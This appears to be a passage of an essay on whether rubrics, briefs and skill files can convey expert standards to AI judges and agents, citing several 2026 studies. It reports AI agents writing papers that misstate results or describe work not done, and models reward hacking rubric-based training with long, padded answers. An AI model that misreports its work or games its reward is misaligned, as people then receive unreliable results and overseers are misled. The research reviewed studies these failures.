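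Four labelled texts barely helped one group of models, while books helped another a great deal. The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why. The first had models apply a criterion, and the second had them write. The second used far more text, and only the second changed the models themselves. The examples also differed in what they could add, because the labels in the first experiment repeated the model's own judgments, while the books, like the 15 comparisons from each quantum researcher, came from someone else.

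The manager could therefore start with a short phrase and check the report the model writes from it. If the report is nearly right, she has avoided describing things the model would have included anyway. If it isn't, giving the model old reports with her verdicts will probably help most where those verdicts differ from what it would have predicted. How many she would need is unknown, because none of these experiments gave a model anything like Sadler's triplets.

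## Do written rubrics capture what experts value in AI work?

While Sadler wanted universities to rely less on rubrics, AI developers have come to rely on them more. They use rubrics to grade open-ended work, such as medical advice, research papers and business memos, and to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers, each answer receives a score called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics or coding, a program can compute the reward by checking the answer or running tests. For open-ended work, a second model checks each answer against a rubric and the results become the reward, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

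People usually have to write a rubric before the model does the work, so rubric-based grading and training are a large test of whether they can say in advance what makes the work good.

### One item and its judge

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gives models 223 tasks from professional life. In one, a manager has to write the goals of a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. The engineer is technically strong, but three colleagues have quit or transferred because of him, and he once sued a former employer for wrongful termination. One rubric item requires that success on every goal depend only on the engineer's own actions. If the plan required him to take part in code reviews, he could tell a court that his colleagues had refused to cooperate.

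The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives the plan and this one question, and answers pass or fail. It does not see the other 14 items, so it cannot excuse a failure here because the plan is good elsewhere. Its instructions tell it to pass a plan that contains the right reasoning in different words. Five of the 15 items are mandatory, and a plan that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise the score is

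0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25h

where g is the share it passes of five items on depth, and h the share of five items on excellence. A plan that passed four of the first five and two of the second would score 0.78.

All 16 models that Maloo tested scored zero on this task, because they wrote ordinary plans for helping an employee improve. Maloo estimates that they would have scored 40 to 60 per cent without the mandatory items.

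Many experienced managers have probably never stated this rule about goals, although it can be stated in one sentence. In Collins's terms, it was relational knowledge. Maloo found such rules by asking what a conventional plan would let the engineer argue in court, which is easier to answer than what makes a plan good.

### Criteria set before anyone saw the papers

A more direct test is to ask experts for their criteria, show them finished work, and see whether they complain about anything else. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and stated the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. An AI agent turned these into detailed rubrics and task descriptions, which the scientists then corrected line by line, making 112 edits. For example, one scientist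 broadened an item on whether a paper grounded its method in the literature, from the literature on a narrow technique to that of physics, chemistry and applied mathematics. The scientists may have expressed some of their knowledge only because they had a draft to correct.

Nine AI agents then wrote 15 papers each, one per problem. According to a judge model, GPT-6 Astra, none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed on integrity, most often because the paper did not match its own code, reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, or described work that the agent had not done.

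To check the rubrics, the researchers gave each original paper's author three of the AI papers, without revealing which agent had written which, and asked three questions about each one. They split the answers into separate criticisms, then counted how many of them a rubric item addressed and how often the judge had reached the same verdict.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | A rubric item addressed it | The judge also agreed |
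|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer find? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the quality or impact of your own paper? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

When the researchers averaged the results paper by paper, the rubrics covered 97 per cent of the major weaknesses and 89 per cent of the criticisms about quality and impact. Among the criticisms covered, the judge agreed with the scientists on 80 per cent of the major weaknesses and 69 per cent of those about quality and impact. If every criticism counts equally, as in the table, coverage of quality and impact falls to 75 per cent, because the rubrics missed most in the papers with the most criticisms, and agreement falls to 64 per cent.

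The two kinds of misses match two of Sadler's claims. On quality and impact, 18 criticisms concerned something the rubrics left out, which shows that the list of criteria was incomplete. One scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story. On another 20, the rubrics had a relevant item but the judge disagreed with the scientist. In one such case, a scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it motivated the new method. Two items asked about this, and the judge confidently gave the paper credit on both because it compared its method with several earlier ones. Those comparisons did not explain why the method took the form it did, so the items included the right criterion without explaining what it takes to meet it.

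Lee and colleagues therefore treat their rubrics as necessary conditions for a paper to succeed, but leave it to experts to judge whether a paper that meets them is good science. Sibley similarly argued that neutral descriptions of an artwork can rule out an aesthetic quality but never guarantee one.

The perfect result on the first question is less impressive than it looks because no paper met all the conditions. A judge that rejected every paper would have agreed with every scientist who did the same. The study also could not show whether a paper that passed every item would satisfy a scientist, because no paper did pass every item. The scientists who criticised the papers had already edited the rubrics, which may have influenced what they looked for. Criticisms from other scientists in the same fields would be a harder test.

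### Teaching a judge to read the rubric

Even a rubric that works for people may not work for a model. For *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) built 129 tasks from real requests to coding agents. Experts chose 11 criteria, such as robustness and readability, and described what earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each. Two developers independently scored a set of finished work, and a third person reviewed their scores and reasons, then set the final scores. A judge model given the same rubric did not match the human scores closely enough.

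The researchers kept the criteria, weights and human scores fixed and rewrote the judge's instructions over several rounds, using cases where the judge had disagreed with people. The new instructions specified what evidence to inspect, how to tell levels of severity apart, and which criterion each defect belongs to. For robustness, for example, the judge had to check whether a program that catches an error handles it usefully or just hides it. The developers had needed less guidance because they could draw on professional experience.

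The revised judge still agreed with the developers much less than they agreed with each other. On 56 pieces of work, the average Cohen's kappa was 0.14 between the judge and a developer, and 0.34 between the two developers. Agreement with the final scores was 0.17 for the judge and 0.54 for the developers, but the developers had an advantage because the third person had read their scores. The judge was as good as people at deciding whether work was usable at all, matching the final verdict 93 per cent of the time, but it had difficulty assigning levels. On readability, the developers' own kappa was 0.00, which may mean that they had no shared standard to pass on, or only that almost everything got the same score.

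This result partly favours written criteria, because the researchers turned lessons from individual cases into general instructions. But people had to score the cases before anyone knew which instructions the judge needed.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shi and colleagues could keep the human scores fixed while they revised the judge's instructions. Outside such studies, people's criteria often change as they grade. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this *criteria drift*. One of their participants remarked that people "know a bad output when they see it". They compare the drift to the way teachers update a rubric as they find common errors, and note that switching to a new model can restart it because the new model's outputs will have different faults. They also consider whether participants' criteria would have settled with another hour or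 two of grading.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) later found the same behaviour but interpreted it more cautiously. People who had already listed their criteria added more after seeing a model's outputs, especially about formatting and readability. The study leaves open whether their standards had changed or they were reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. A manager who reads three reports with illegible tables may well add a criterion about tables. She probably always wanted legible tables, so in Sadler's terms a latent criterion has become manifest. But when she decides how much space a lease deserves, she may be settling that question for the first time, as Hart's lawmakers do.

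*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises grading tools that require people to state their criteria at the start. It also argues that collecting criteria from outputs is not enough for scoring. Someone has to compare works to find what those with the same score share and what separates them from the next group. The resulting rules must also account for criteria that interact. Sadler's examiners would do much the same when they explain why a work deserves a pass but not the grade above.

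Criteria drift seems to conflict with the finding in *Into the Unknown* that criteria set in advance covered nearly all the major weaknesses. Part of the explanation may be that the scientists had worked on these problems for years and knew how a follow-up was likely to go wrong. Someone who asks a model for an unfamiliar kind of document has no such experience. Covering a weakness is also easier than judging it correctly, since a broad criterion on the quality of the analysis would cover many different complaints.

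### Choosing between finished works

Graders can avoid stating criteria in advance by comparing finished works. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 220 public tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Professionals see an AI system's work next to a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. OpenAI says it uses comparisons because experts care about structure, style and relevance as well as correctness, and because a win rate can still measure progress as models improve. The human work also provides a reference point, which a scale built only from comparisons lacks. But every comparison takes an expert's time, and the choice alone does not show a developer what to fix.

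Replacing the expert with a model saves time, but it is again uncertain whether the model judges well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, advises developers to validate both comparisons and absolute scores in the setting where they will use them.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived the written rubrics for *FinProBench* from finished work. They collected 1,723 documents by practitioners in 57 financial occupations and had a model extract the qualities that appeared in at least 60 per cent of an occupation's documents. Brokers' research reports, for example, always include a section on risk, although nobody asks for one. In 30 conventional occupations, rubrics that a model wrote from the task description alone scored 89.2 per cent on the researchers' measure, against 90.7 for those derived from documents. In 27 more specialised occupations, the gap was much wider, at 78.0 per cent against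 99.1. This fits the idea that a short description is enough only when the model already knows the standard.

The method identifies what professionals usually do, which may differ from what makes their work good. When model judges applied the rubrics, real documents averaged 73.7 out of 100 and documents by three AI systems averaged about 70, with overlapping margins of error. The AI documents may have been nearly as good, or the rubrics may have missed what made the human ones better. Asking a panel of experts to choose between the documents could help show which explanation is right.

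### The case for narrow questions

Maloo splits quality into yes-or-no questions, citing work OpenAI published in 2024 which found that models are better at judging specific claims, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than at rating a whole response. Mahmoud and colleagues provide some indirect support. On single criteria for medical and scientific answers, an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority of three leading models about 92 per cent of the time. Those three agreed with human graders roughly as well as human graders agree with one another. So models can answer many narrow questions well, but these figures do not show whether they are worse at rating overall quality.

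A rubric also gives people something to argue about and work from. A lawyer who thinks Maloo's rule about goals is too strict can point to the item and propose a different one. In *Trace2Eval*, agents that received feedback based on the rubric raised their scores by an average of 10 points. After the feedback, one agent that had left a placeholder for an application's pages added working forms and navigation. Agents that tried again with only the original request gained between 2 and 7 points. Since the same rubric scored the revised work, some of the extra gain may have come from agents tailoring their work to it.

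In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list nine common faults in rubrics, including subjective language, missing criteria and redundancy. They also found that 10 of 48 rubrics written by experts based more of the score on requirements that a panel considered less essential. But a language model played all five experts on the panel, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns that agreement among model judges is not sufficient validation. The result is a good reason for experts to recheck their weights, but it doesn't prove that the weights are wrong.

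Asking a model to check a rubric is not yet reliable. Aich and colleagues damaged good rubrics in known ways, then showed a leading model both damaged and undamaged rubrics and asked it to name the fault, if any. It was right 57 per cent of the time and recognised only 18 per cent of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier compared 17 measurements of each damaged rubric with those of the original and identified the fault 75 per cent of the time.

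### Training against a rubric

Reinforcement learning comes close to automating Sadler's test for a set of criteria, because it pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, whether or not the answers are good. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes small models trained on medical questions with a reward that added up points for each rubric criterion. One model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, based on physician-written criteria kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

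The reward had encouraged this. When the researchers edited the original model's answers before any training, naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Warehouse report B got the higher score in much the same way.

A different rule for combining the criteria reduced the damage. Suppose a group of three criteria earns points only if an answer meets all three, and a model meets them independently with probabilities p, q and r. The group's expected points are its weight multiplied by pqr, so the benefit of increasing p is proportional to qr, which is 0.81 when q and r are both 0.9 but only 0.04 when they are both 0.2. A stray piece of advice therefore adds almost no points until the model usually meets the other two criteria.

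Grouping the criteria this way, without rewording them, recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 per cent, which fits Sadler's argument for holistic grading. The full method grouped the criteria and added a clause to each group that cancelled its points for a specific failure, such as delaying urgent care.

| Model with 4 billion parameters | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
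|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with added points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with groups and failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Even with groups and failure clauses, the trained model was less appropriate than the original, though the original did well partly by giving cautious answers that left most requirements unmet. Training the model to imitate sample answers from the same rubric data, without any reward, made it more appropriate than the original. The criteria that exposed the problem were also written down, so these results count more against adding up points than against written criteria. Models did all the scoring, and clinicians might have scored the answers differently. The damage was not universal, since model judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model on writing tasks.

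Mahmoud and colleagues separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. At each check during training, they took the medical criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with a weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a stronger one. The weak judge often accepted answers that had only one of two required elements, or gave credit for claims that the answers only implied.

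Training with a stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. Models that graded with the rubric still preferred the trained model's answers, while models that graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics omitted important faults of this kind.

Other studies found related failures. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports that scores for some aspects of quality fell as the total rose, partly because the rubrics had more items on other aspects. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a judge that could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. At one late stage of training, all eight answers received full marks on 41 per cent of the questions, so the scores no longer distinguished them.

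Developers can add a rubric item for each new fault, and Lee and colleagues suggest doing this with the scientists' later criticisms. But someone has to notice the fault first, as with the Pong program's endless rallies.

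## What can written instructions alone specify for an AI agent?

People who delegate to an agent can assume that it knows more than a student, who may not yet know what a good essay is, and less than a colleague who has worked with them for two years. An agent usually starts with the same gaps as a new analyst, who knows what reports are like in general but not what this board dislikes, which words the company uses oddly, or why an earlier proposal failed.

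The analyst fills the gaps as he works, while an agent depends on what somebody has stored for it. Either can ask questions, but only after realising there is something to ask about.

### Conventions nobody wrote down

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, studied programming tasks that depend on a particular project's conventions. An agent using the model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1 per cent of them. Giving it the source code of every component the correct solution relies on raised this to about 23 per cent. The researchers then had the agent explore the project and summarise what it learned about those components, but the summaries added only about one percentage point.

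In one task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a system for answering questions from a collection of documents. Such a system turns each question and each passage into a list of numbers, then looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. This project put every question into a standard template before converting it, so the passages needed the same template, but the code didn't document this. The agent converted the passages without the template. It also didn't add its language model to a shared register where other parts of the program look for one, so those parts would silently use a default model.

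The function ran without errors but failed every test. The agent never looked for either convention, and nothing in its recorded reasoning suggests that it suspected anything was missing.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call such knowledge tacit, but each convention fits in a sentence. In Collins's terms it was relational, and the researchers' own remedy supports this reading, because it put the conventions into words once practice had revealed what to write. An agent practised by rewriting functions that already existed in the project, comparing its results with the originals and revising its code. It then wrote short notes on what had gone wrong. Later agents received each note automatically when they reached the relevant code, and their success rate was 16.7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with the best rival method.

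Practice worked because there was a correct function to compare with. An agent practising on board reports could compare its draft with an old report, but a difference might be a fault in the draft, an improvement or neither.

Companies have similar conventions. Suppose "committed cost" at the manager's company includes the penalty for ending a lease early. An agent that took the phrase in its ordinary sense would produce a tidy, well-sourced table with the wrong totals, and would have no reason to ask what the phrase meant.

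### What the model already knows

A capable model may already know what competent work looks like, so most of a long brief may be unnecessary. *EvoSkill* (2026) reflects this view in its instructions for writing skill files, which recommend keeping the files short to "let Claude's intelligence fill in the gaps" (Claude is Anthropic's model).

Kassis (2026) found some incidental support for it in *MIMEO*. MIMEO is a tool that collects a named expert's public essays, talks and interviews and compiles them into a skill file. Kassis made files for four experts and tested whether they changed what an agent could recall, how recognisable it was as the expert, and what it decided.

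The files helped with recall. Agents with the files correctly answered all 20 questions about obscure positions the experts had taken, while agents working from memory got at most 10 right. The perfect score was unsurprising because Kassis had written the questions from the same material as the files. A simple keyword search of that material answered 15 to 17.

The tests of judgement were inconclusive because every agent did so well that a file had almost no room to help. In engineering tasks with planted problems, agents found 94 to 97 per cent of the problems with or without a file. On 16 new scenarios that called for the experts' principles, every version scored between 94 and 100 per cent. The results do show that the agent's ordinary judgement already matched nearly all the answers Kassis was looking for. Kassis proposes testing decisions where an expert's documented view differs from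 what the model would do by default. The manager's brief is likewise most useful for decisions on which she would disagree with a competent stranger.

Instructions that a model writes from its own general knowledge can make an agent perform worse. Agents with a one-line persona or a profile written from memory attributed the wrong position to the expert on 1 to 4 of the 20 obscure questions, while the agent with no file never did. In *SkillsBench* (2026), models wrote skill files for tasks before anyone had attempted them. In all three set-ups, agents with these files did worse than agents with no skill files.

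But a file can help without telling the model anything new. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, compared agents' work with and without skill files and classified what the files had contributed. The files kept the agent to a reliable sequence of steps in 65.7 per cent of cases and supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5 per cent. Files distilled from five successful runs raised one agent's success rate on command-line tasks from 59 to 75 per cent, while files distilled from five failures lowered it to 52. These files came from agents' own earlier runs, so supplying missing knowledge would probably matter more in a file written by someone who knows the company.

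### What experts can write down

Experts can sometimes state what an agent needs in about an hour. For *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) interviewed two experts at the engineering company Siemens for 60 to 90 minutes each about charts of simulation results. One said that any analysis should begin by checking whether the results had settled. The other wanted at most two variables on certain plots, with dashed lines for any that had not settled. The researchers turned such advice into code and instructions for an agent. The agent's output scored 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.85 for a model that could search reference material but had no expert rules.

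The agent also had other new components, so the rules may not account for the whole gain. The researchers classed the advice about dashed lines as tacit, but the expert had stated it in an interview and seems to have needed only to be asked.

Experts may still leave out part of what they do when they explain it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used short exchanges in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics and an expert teacher replies. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write guides, some of them after it had read 320 of the exchanges. People who had never tutored mathematics then replied to pupils' mistakes, using one guide or none. The table shows how far their replies fell short of the experts' on a ten-point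 scale.

| Guide | Gap between experts and novices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| By GPT-4o, without seeing any exchanges | 0.48 |
| By GPT-4o from the exchanges, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| By GPT-4o from the exchanges, with any number of steps | −0.09 |

The best guide consisted entirely of words, so its success counts in favor of written instructions, but those words came from watching experts rather than asking them. The guide's advantage disappeared when GPT-4o had to fit everything into three steps, so its format mattered too.

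GPT-4o's guide improved on the experts' guide mainly by making the replies more caring. It had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for ending with encouragement, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one of ten options. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and it scored those it wrote using its best guide above the experts' own. The scale may therefore reward visible kindness more than good teachers would.

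*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes a much larger case in which behaviour was also a useful source. An assistant was trained on the conversations of successful support workers. When more than 5,000 workers began using it, productivity rose by 15 per cent on average, with the largest gains among novices.

People can be wrong about their own preferences too. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people compare situations in which they might want AI to draft something. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it did not predict their choices. Predictions based on their stated preferences were right 57.7 per cent of the time, against 61.3 per cent for predictions based on their actual choices. The difference is small, and the study covered when people want help, not what they consider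 good, but it is a reason to check a brief against past decisions.

Another approach is to question experts about a case they have just handled. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, did this with 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management. In one task, an employee complained about a manager but asked for the complaint to stay private. Participants decided what to do, explained why, and then answered follow-up questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model turned their responses into a draft skill for them to correct.

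Participants changed little in the drafts. The drafts may have been nearly complete, or people may find it hard to see what is missing from a description of their own work. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it measured willingness to share rather than how well an agent could work from the skills. Of the 30 participants whose material would go to AI systems, 23 agreed to share it, compared with 30 of the 31 whose material would go to other professionals. Participants worried about losing control of their knowledge and about AI replacing them. Some expertise may therefore be missing from skill files because experts prefer to keep it to themselves, as the laser builders did.

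### Having a rule and following it

Even a clear instruction may have no effect. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that users had given coding agents, such as an instruction to clean up temporary files before finishing. They gave six models 19 new tasks to which the same preferences applied, and made 29 checks of whether the agents had followed them.

| What the agent received | Preferences met |
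|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Past corrections found by a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in prose | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in prose | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks while the agent worked | 70.1% |

Writing the rules down helped a lot, but agents still violated nearly half the preferences. Sometimes an agent repeated a rule in its plan and then broke it. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) similarly distinguishes between requirements missing from a skill file and those the file contains but the agent does not follow.

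This makes it harder to infer the limits of language from an agent's failures. If the manager wrote "put the recommendation on page one" and finds it on page nine, rewording the instruction is unlikely to help. She needs something that checks page one and returns the report if the recommendation isn't there. In *TellOnce*, a program checks the simple rules and a language model checks those that need interpreting. Clear rules that neither can check reliably remain as guidance.

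The agent may not even read the right file. In Kassis's tests, an agent left to decide for itself opened the expert's file in 5 of 16 runs. Jiang, Huang and colleagues found that when the number of available skill files grew from 5 to 100, the proportion of intended files among those agents used fell from 29.6 to 3.3 per cent. Success rates barely changed, partly because related files could also be useful. But a related file would not contain the company's definition of "committed cost". *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) points out that no compiler confirms that an agent has loaded the right skill.

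Skill files are already common. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) drew on about 3.8 million of them from public code repositories on GitHub. Many seem to record earlier mistakes. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that half of the skills it examined covered handling failures and 45 per cent prohibited particular actions. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) cites a study of 238 skill files in which over 99 per cent departed from recommended practice in at least one way, and Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, reports that such flaws rarely disappear as files change. These flaws do not necessarily make an agent's work worse, but their persistence suggests that few people go back to improve what they wrote.

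### Showing the agent

Instead of describing a task, a person can record herself doing it. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested whether such recordings help an AI agent complete 85 tasks in Google Slides. For 43 of the tasks, the written description was vague, such as a request to make a slide look more professional. The agent completed 33 of these without a demonstration. It completed 39 when given a recording of the clicks and keystrokes grouped under headings such as "Open text box tool", and 37 when given the same steps in an ungrouped list. On the other 42 tasks, which had precise descriptions, demonstrations made no significant difference.

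One of the vague tasks was to add contact information to a slide that had no space for body text. Without a demonstration, the agent tried to write in a space that did not exist. The recorded demonstration showed it how to create a text box.

This is knowledge of procedure. The researchers' program counted the task "make title and subtitle consistent" as done if both had the same type size and weight, whatever size and weight the agent chose. The experiment therefore shows that a demonstration can teach an agent how to change a slide, but it does not show that a demonstration can teach an agent to recognise a good one.

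Examples of finished work are closer to what Sadler had in mind, but results with them are mixed. In *Show and Tell* (2025), models wrote programs in a concise style and later extended them. Instructions combined with examples worked best, then instructions alone, then examples alone. The examples mostly influenced the first draft, while the instructions continued to influence what the models added later. An agent that drafts and revises a report over many steps might likewise drift away from the old report it was given as an example. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models five samples of an ordinary person's writing in its main experiments and concluded that the models still struggled to imitate such authors. Newer models may do better.

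A manager who corrects drafts produces examples without extra work. An agent can use these edits in two ways, both of which appear in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026). It can read pairs of original and edited drafts before writing the next one, or it can infer a list of preferences from them and follow that. A list is easier for the manager to inspect. If it includes "prefers short paragraphs" because she once shortened a paragraph to fit the page, she can delete that line.

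Edits are incomplete evidence of what a user wants, though. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) simulates "weak" users, who correct only some of the things they dislike. If a manager rewrites the paragraph on the lease and leaves two pages on loading bays alone, that does not mean the manager approves of those pages. The simulated users' preferences also depend on the kind of document, so an agent may wrongly apply a lesson from a board report to a staff notice.

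### A brief for a board paper

The title of *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) suggests a useful way to sort the demands in a brief. Suppose the manager now gives the warehouse question to an agent and lists everything she wants. For each demand, she can consider whether a test could check it, a few sentences would convey it, or the agent would need a judged example or comments on a draft.

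| Demand | Way of conveying it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten pages, with the recommendation on page one | Automatic check | A few minutes to set up |
| A source for every figure, and totals that add up | Automatic check, and a person who opens some of the sources | The agent may satisfy the check with poor sources |
| "Committed cost" includes the penalty for ending a lease early | One sentence | Someone must realise that an outsider would not know this |
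| Two directors have run warehouses, and the board once rejected a plan that left out moving costs | A short paragraph | It goes out of date when the board changes |
| Most space for whatever the decision depends on | One sentence, then comments on an outline | Ten minutes for each report |
| Enough about the lease for the board to weigh the risk | An old report with notes, or comments on a draft | Time to find and annotate the report |
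| Open about doubts without seeming evasive | Several old reports with verdicts and reasons, or comments on a draft | The most time, and access to confidential papers |

The first two demands need little explanation. The next two are local, so an agent could not guess them, but written instructions can convey them fully. People can easily forget that local standards like these need to be written down.

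Written instructions can convey more when they include reasons. *Mise en Place for Agentic Coding* (2026) recommends recording why a project needs something as well as what it needs, so that agents can make small decisions that fit its purpose. If the manager adds that directors read the report on their phones on the way to the meeting, the agent can infer that it should avoid a table with twelve columns, even though no rule mentions tables. But an agent that knows the reason for a rule may also decide that the rule does not apply in a particular case. The manager may therefore prefer to state the rule about sources without an explanation and have a program enforce it.

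The analyst's report was badly proportioned, though she could not name that fault at first. A sentence about proportion in the instructions helps, but she can also ask the agent for an outline with the planned length of each section. If the outline gives two pages to loading bays and three lines to the lease, she can correct it in a minute, before the agent writes the report. She cannot tell from an outline whether the finished report will sound evasive.

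For the last two demands, she has last year's report on the depot. Nguyen and colleagues' calculations suggest that such an example helps most when her description might bring to mind the wrong kind of document. But the example could also mislead the agent. Suppose the depot's lease had twenty years to run, so half a page about it was plenty. An agent that copied that report's proportions would repeat the analyst's mistake. A note such as "half a page was enough here because the lease was long and nobody could end it early" prevents this, which is why Sadler attached a justification to each work in his triplets.

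Whether the notes are worth writing depends on how often she needs such reports. If choosing and annotating old reports takes three hours and saves twenty minutes of corrections on each new one, she recovers the time after nine reports. For a single report about a warehouse, she would do better to comment on the draft. If she expects more, she could follow the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which recommends doing the job once with the model, having the model write a minimal skill file from what happened, and testing the file on a genuinely different example. The user then corrects the result by hand and adds the general lesson to the file, leaving out incidental detail.

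A two-line brief might be enough for something more ordinary, such as a summary of the public rules on planning permission for warehouses. Even for the board, she can start with a short brief and correct the faults she sees when she reads the first draft, such as a neglected lease or an evasive tone. She could not catch a misunderstanding of "committed cost" this way, because the wrong total would look just as convincing as the right one. She should therefore put such local facts in the brief before the agent starts, but can leave much of the rest until she has a draft to react to.
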